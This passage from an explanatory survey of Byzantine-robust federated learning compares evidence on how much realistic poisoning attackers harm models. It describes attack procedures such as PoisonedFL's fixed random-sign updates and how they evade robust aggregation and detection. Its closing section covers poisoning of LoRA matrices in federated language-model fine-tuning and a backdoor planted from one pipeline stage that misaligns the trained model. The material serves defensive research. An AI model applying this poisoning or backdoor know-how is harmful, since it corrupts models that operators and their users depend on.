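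FLTrust has an error bound that limits the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones for any number of Byzantine workers. But the bound assumes a strongly convex population loss, so it does not cover the neural networks on which FLTrust was mainly tested.

Two bounds rely on conditions weaker than strong convexity. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, and Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) assume that the loss is star-convex. Neither paper shows that the network in its main experiments meets its condition.

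### What a held-out test certifies

A server with trusted data can bound the error of a finished network without any assumption about its loss, its training or the number of Byzantine workers. It needs $N$ labelled examples that played no part in training and that come from the distribution on which people will use the model. If the model gets a share $\hat p$ of them wrong, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for its true error rate is

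$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}} .$$

For 120 mistakes on 1,000 examples, $\hat p$ is 0.12 and the margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.12\times0.88/1000} \approx 0.020$, so the true error rate is probably between 10 and 14 per cent. With 12 mistakes on 100 examples, the observed rate is the same, but the exact interval is wider, from 6.4 to 20.0 per cent.

For a dataset the size of MNIST, a confidence interval for the model's error on held-out test examples is far more informative than the convergence theorems, and its width does not depend on the number of parameters. The interval also holds for a model that an attacker has influenced, as long as the attacker could not see or influence the test examples.

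The server may want to test many models from one run and keep the best, which calls for a wider margin because one of them may look good by luck. With probability at least $1-\delta$, none of $K$ models has a true error rate that exceeds its observed rate by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

For $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 1.2 percentage points for one model and 2.3 for 2,000 models. It holds only if the test examples did not influence the training. LFR and FLTrust use their trusted data in every round, so a server that runs either one needs a separate set for the final test.

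Testing on held-out data does not help the server find a good model if training never produced one. When Fang and colleagues attacked Krum, even the best network of the run had a test error of 70 per cent. A held-out test would have revealed the failure, but the server would have had no better model to choose.

The server could train a model only on its own trusted data, test it alongside the federated model, and keep the better one. This ensures that the result is not much worse than the model trained on trusted data alone. With 100 trusted examples, however, that model may not be very accurate, and any examples used to train it are no longer available for the test.

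The certificate also applies only to the distribution the test examples come from. If they all come from one hospital, the interval may not hold for patients elsewhere. Detecting attacks on rare inputs requires a separate test. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on one kind of input is below 1 per cent, the server would need about 300 examples of that kind, and the model would have to classify them all correctly.

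## How much error realistic attackers cause

Most of the damaging attacks described so far gave the attacker at least a fifth of the workers. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that hardly anyone could control that many workers in a production system, and that realistic attacks do little harm. In later studies, attackers who could register fake workers reduced models' accuracy to the level of random guessing.

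### The case that the harm is small

Google's Gboard keyboard, which learns to predict the next word by federated learning, has about a billion installations. An attacker who wanted to control 25 per cent of them would need 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, so the hardware alone would cost over $6 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often, and could use the same access to commit bank fraud instead of corrupting the model.

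They consider two attackers realistic in systems with thousands to billions of devices. One breaks into devices and sends arbitrary vectors (model poisoning), but controls at most 0.01 per cent of the workers. The other only corrupts the training data on the devices (data poisoning) and reaches at most 0.1 per cent. They assume the provider already prevents anyone from registering large numbers of fake workers.

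Their data-poisoning attack trains on large amounts of data with flipped labels. Their model-poisoning attack trains the model to increase its loss, then rescales the resulting update to do as much damage as the aggregation rule allows. Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so the attacker can multiply it by $10^{20}$. The table gives the test accuracy their introduction reports for plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

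| Dataset | Workers | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of workers | Model poisoning, 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(The results section of the same paper gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 percentage points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. In the two smaller populations, 0.01 per cent is less than one worker, so the simulation presumably drew Byzantine workers at random at that rate.)

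Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, but also write that a drop from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 would be significant for a commercial service. Two of the model-poisoning losses in the table are larger than that.

Robust rules did better at the same attacker fractions. With MultiKrum, the trimmed mean or norm-bounding, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any of the three datasets. Norm-bounding, the simplest of these defences, shortens every update that exceeds a fixed length and then averages all the updates. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of the workers compromised, accuracy did not fall with MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5 percentage points with norm-bounding.

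Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical when a few banks or hospitals train a model together, because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained software. Contracts do not prevent hardware faults, however. The researchers tested only data poisoning in this setting, and it did no harm even with plain averaging.

### Why sampling a few workers helps

In each round, the server selected only 25 or 50 workers. If a share $\alpha$ of all workers is Byzantine and the server draws $k$ of them at random, the probability that a round contains no Byzantine worker is about

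$$(1-\alpha)^k .$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.01 per cent and $k = 50$, only about one round in 200 includes any Byzantine workers, and honest workers have the rounds in between to repair the damage. An affected round usually has only one Byzantine worker among the 50. The smallest possible $\kappa$ is then 1/48, so the best rule limits the error to 0.14 times the spread of the honest vectors, compared with 0.58 times when ten of the 50 are Byzantine.

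This explains the results for robust rules but only partly explains those for plain averaging. Over 500 rounds of FEMNIST training, the server makes 25,000 selections, so it picks a Byzantine worker 2.5 times on average and at least once in 92 per cent of runs. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, a single such selection stops all further learning, so an operator who deployed the final model would usually get a useless one. They report the highest accuracy of any round, so their figures for plain averaging probably show the model's accuracy before a Byzantine worker was first selected.

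The number of workers per round also matters. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention production systems that select up to 5,000 workers at a time. If 0.01 per cent of all workers were compromised, 39 per cent of rounds that size would contain at least one Byzantine worker. A robust rule could easily tolerate one bad vector in 5,000, but the plain average could not. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the plain average was the only rule federated applications used in practice in 2021.

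No theorem shows that a low probability of attack implies low error. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani et al., 2024) analyses robust aggregation when randomly selected workers each take several local steps. Its theorem covers non-convex losses, but it bounds only the expected squared gradient norm of a model chosen at random from the run.

They also show that sampling can make the server's task harder. The number of Byzantine workers in the sample varies from round to round, and the guarantee fails if it ever exceeds the server's limit $\hat f$. Suppose 0.1 per cent of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws 50 workers in each of 500 rounds. To be 99 per cent sure that no round exceeds the limit, their lemma requires $\hat f = 4$. An exact binomial calculation gives 2, which is still 4 per cent of the sample and 40 times the share in the population.

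A small sample is more likely to have a Byzantine majority when there are more attackers. To rule this out with the same confidence, the lemma requires about 25 workers per round if 10 per cent of all workers are Byzantine, and more than 500 if 40 per cent are.

### Attacks with fake workers

An attacker can create fake workers without breaking into anyone's phone. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) points out that free software can emulate many Android phones on one computer, and that the attacker fully controls all of them. These fake workers have no real data and know only the current model, which the server sends to every worker it selects.

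This is enough for a simple attack. The attacker picks a model $w'$ that performs badly, for example one with random parameters. In round $t$, every fake worker sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

which pulls the current model towards $w'$. The factor $\lambda$ was $10^6$ in most experiments.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 honest workers and reported the number of fake workers as a percentage of the honest ones. With plain averaging, 1 per cent fake workers was enough to reduce the model to guessing on all three datasets. With the trimmed mean, 10 per cent fake workers lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32 per cent, and 25 per cent lowered it by 49 per cent. When 10 per cent fake workers sent random noise or reversed the previous round's update, they lowered accuracy by at most 4 per cent.

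Limiting the length of the updates before applying the trimmed mean did not prevent the attack from reducing accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the best accuracy under attack at any length limit was 68 per cent, compared with 85 per cent with no attack and no limit. A tighter limit reduced the attacker's influence but also shortened the honest updates, so the model learned less.

### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

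Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that an attack's malicious updates often cancel each other across rounds. They trained a network on MNIST with the trimmed mean and measured how often the malicious update to each parameter changed sign between rounds. With Fang and colleagues' attack, about 10 per cent of the signs flipped per round during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the test error was high. Later, more than 40 per cent flipped per round, and the network recovered even though the attack continued.

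A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker can move a parameter by $a$ per round, and the direction reverses with probability $q$ each time. Ignoring the honest gradients, the typical displacement after $T$ rounds is about

$$a\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

for $q > 0$, and $aT$ if the direction never changes. After 1,000 rounds, the parameter has moved about $39a$ if $q = 0.4$, $95a$ if $q = 0.1$ and $1{,}000a$ if $q = 0$. Honest gradients push back, though only where moving the parameter raises the loss noticeably.

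Cao and Gong also aimed for consistency by pulling towards a fixed model. But the pull on a parameter reverses whenever the parameter overshoots its target, which is presumably why more than 35 per cent of the signs still flipped in every round. PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie and colleagues propose, fixes the direction itself:

1. Before training, the attacker draws a random sign, plus or minus, for every parameter. All fake workers use these signs in every round.
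2. The attacker estimates how large the honest updates are in each parameter. For this, it takes the last change in the model and subtracts the fake workers' own contribution, scaled to the same length. The next malicious update copies these proportions.
3. The attacker checks whether the model's movement over the last 50 rounds matches the chosen signs more often than chance would explain. If not, the server has probably been rejecting the updates, so the attacker makes them 30 per cent shorter, down to a minimum.

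Moving a network far enough in a random direction ruins it, so the attacker does not need to find a direction that leads to a particular bad minimum. The attacker also does not need to know the honest workers' data or updates, or the server's aggregation rule.

The main experiments used 1,200 honest workers and 240 fake ones, so one worker in six was Byzantine. The server selected 10 per cent of all workers per round. The table gives the test error in per cent for two of the five datasets. FLAME is another robust aggregation rule. FLCert trains several models on separate groups of workers and takes a majority vote, and FLDetector looks for workers whose updates are inconsistent over time.

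| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, MPAF | MNIST, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, MPAF | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 90 | 90 | 9 | 99 | 99 |
| MultiKrum | 2 | 3 | 75 | 11 | 12 | 74 |
| Median | 5 | 9 | 86 | 17 | 37 | 71 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 11 | 89 | 8 | 35 | 54 |
| Norm-bounding | 2 | 31 | 90 | 8 | 26 | 71 |
| FLTrust | 3 | 3 | 89 | 21 | 23 | 67 |
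| FLAME | 3 | 3 | 89 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| FLCert | 3 | 6 | 88 | 18 | 35 | 44 |
| FLDetector | 5 | 5 | 90 | 17 | 17 | 99 |

Random guessing gives an error of 90 per cent on MNIST and 99 per cent on Purchase. No defence kept the MNIST error below 75 per cent under the PoisonedFL attack, although several had withstood the MPAF attack. FLDetector did particularly badly because it is designed to detect attackers whose updates are less consistent than PoisonedFL's.

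The error grew with the share of fake workers. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues varied the number of fake workers from 1 to 20 per cent of the number of honest workers, and 5 per cent was enough to defeat every defence except MultiKrum and FLAME.

A server could look for fake workers by checking for workers whose signs never change. This worked until the attacker flipped a random 8 per cent or so of the signs in each round, which hid the fake workers and still ruined the model. Xie and colleagues explain the failure of the robust rules partly by noting that a bounded change in the parameters does not guarantee a small change in the error rate.

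### The assumptions that divide the two sides

Each side's results can be right under its own assumptions. The table compares the main settings.

| | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Cao and Gong | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of Byzantine workers | Compromised devices | Fake devices | Fake devices |
| Share of all workers | At most 0.01% or 0.1% in the realistic cases | 9% by default | 17% by default |
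| Workers per round | 25 or 50 | All by default | 10% |
| Accuracy reported | Best model of the run | Trained model | Trained model |

The attacker's share of the workers probably matters most. If norm-bounding limits each update to length $\tau$, a share $\alpha$ of the workers that always pushes in the same direction can move the model by up to $\alpha\tau T$ over $T$ rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, this is $0.1\,\tau$, a tenth of the maximum length of one update, when 0.01 per cent of workers are Byzantine, and $167\,\tau$ when one in six is. Pushing in a consistent direction therefore achieves little for a very small group, unless training lasts extremely long or the model happens to be near a point where a tiny push decides the outcome.

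The share of workers an attacker can control depends on the size of the system and the provider's checks. A few computers could plausibly emulate 240 phones, but the same ratio of fake to honest workers for Gboard would require 200 million emulated phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect device authenticity checks to stop fake workers on a large scale. The experiments with fake workers do not test whether emulated phones would pass such checks, so part of the dispute is about security engineering rather than aggregation rules.

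Low participation protects a system only when Byzantine workers are rare. Cao and Gong found that varying the share of workers selected from 1 to 100 per cent made little difference to their attack on the trimmed mean, and Xie and colleagues found the same for PoisonedFL. If one worker in eleven is fake, a round with eleven workers has about a 65 per cent chance of including a fake one.

Differences between workers' data do not explain the disagreement. Shejwalkar and colleagues distributed the data very unevenly and still measured little damage. Xie and colleagues varied the CIFAR-10 data from one common distribution to a strict separation by class, and PoisonedFL reduced the model's accuracy to that of guessing at every setting. Older attacks were weaker when the honest workers' data were alike.

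Error rates are hard to compare across studies. Even without an attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 error of 13 per cent, while Xie and colleagues, who used a different network, reported 34 per cent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain in *SoK* that most studies test attacks and defences in isolation and under inconsistent settings, so they built a common benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences.

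All three attack studies are simulations on public datasets, not attacks on deployed systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the data of real federated systems are proprietary. A simulation can measure the effect of a given number of Byzantine workers, but not how many an attacker could obtain or how soon the operator would notice. Any test on trusted data would reveal an error of 90 per cent, but the operator might miss a loss of a few points because they do not know how accurate the model would have been without the attack.

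### Language models

Federated fine-tuning of a language model usually changes only a small part of it. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), the pretrained weights stay frozen and the workers train small additions. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, to a weight matrix.

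Fewer parameters do not necessarily make the system safer. Workers submit the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, and nobody checks their product, even though only the product changes the model. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2 that uses two normal-looking matrices with a harmful product. For example, if each entry of the product is a sum of 16 terms of size one with random signs, the sum is typically about 4 in magnitude. An attacker who aligns the signs gets 16 without making any entry of $A$ or $B$ larger.

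When volunteers pool computers to train a large model from scratch, a single machine often cannot hold the whole model. In *pipeline parallelism*, each worker holds a few layers and passes its output to the worker holding the next layers. Robust aggregation does not protect these outputs, because the next worker uses them directly and the server never combines them with others.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted machines between the stages instead. These machines keep a moving average of the messages and flag any worker whose message is unusually far from it. They remove a worker after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is extreme. With this protection, the researchers trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to 176 workers. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, the attacks that would have raised the validation loss most were the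 easiest to detect, and some weak attacks went undetected.

The method relies on all workers being honest during an initial phase and on the workers for the first and last layers being honest. Its theorem again guarantees only convergence, so the evidence that the models remain good comes from the experiments.

The hidden-trigger attacks described earlier are also possible in a pipeline. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker who controls one intermediate stage can plant a backdoor that misaligns the trained model, whatever dataset the other participants use.
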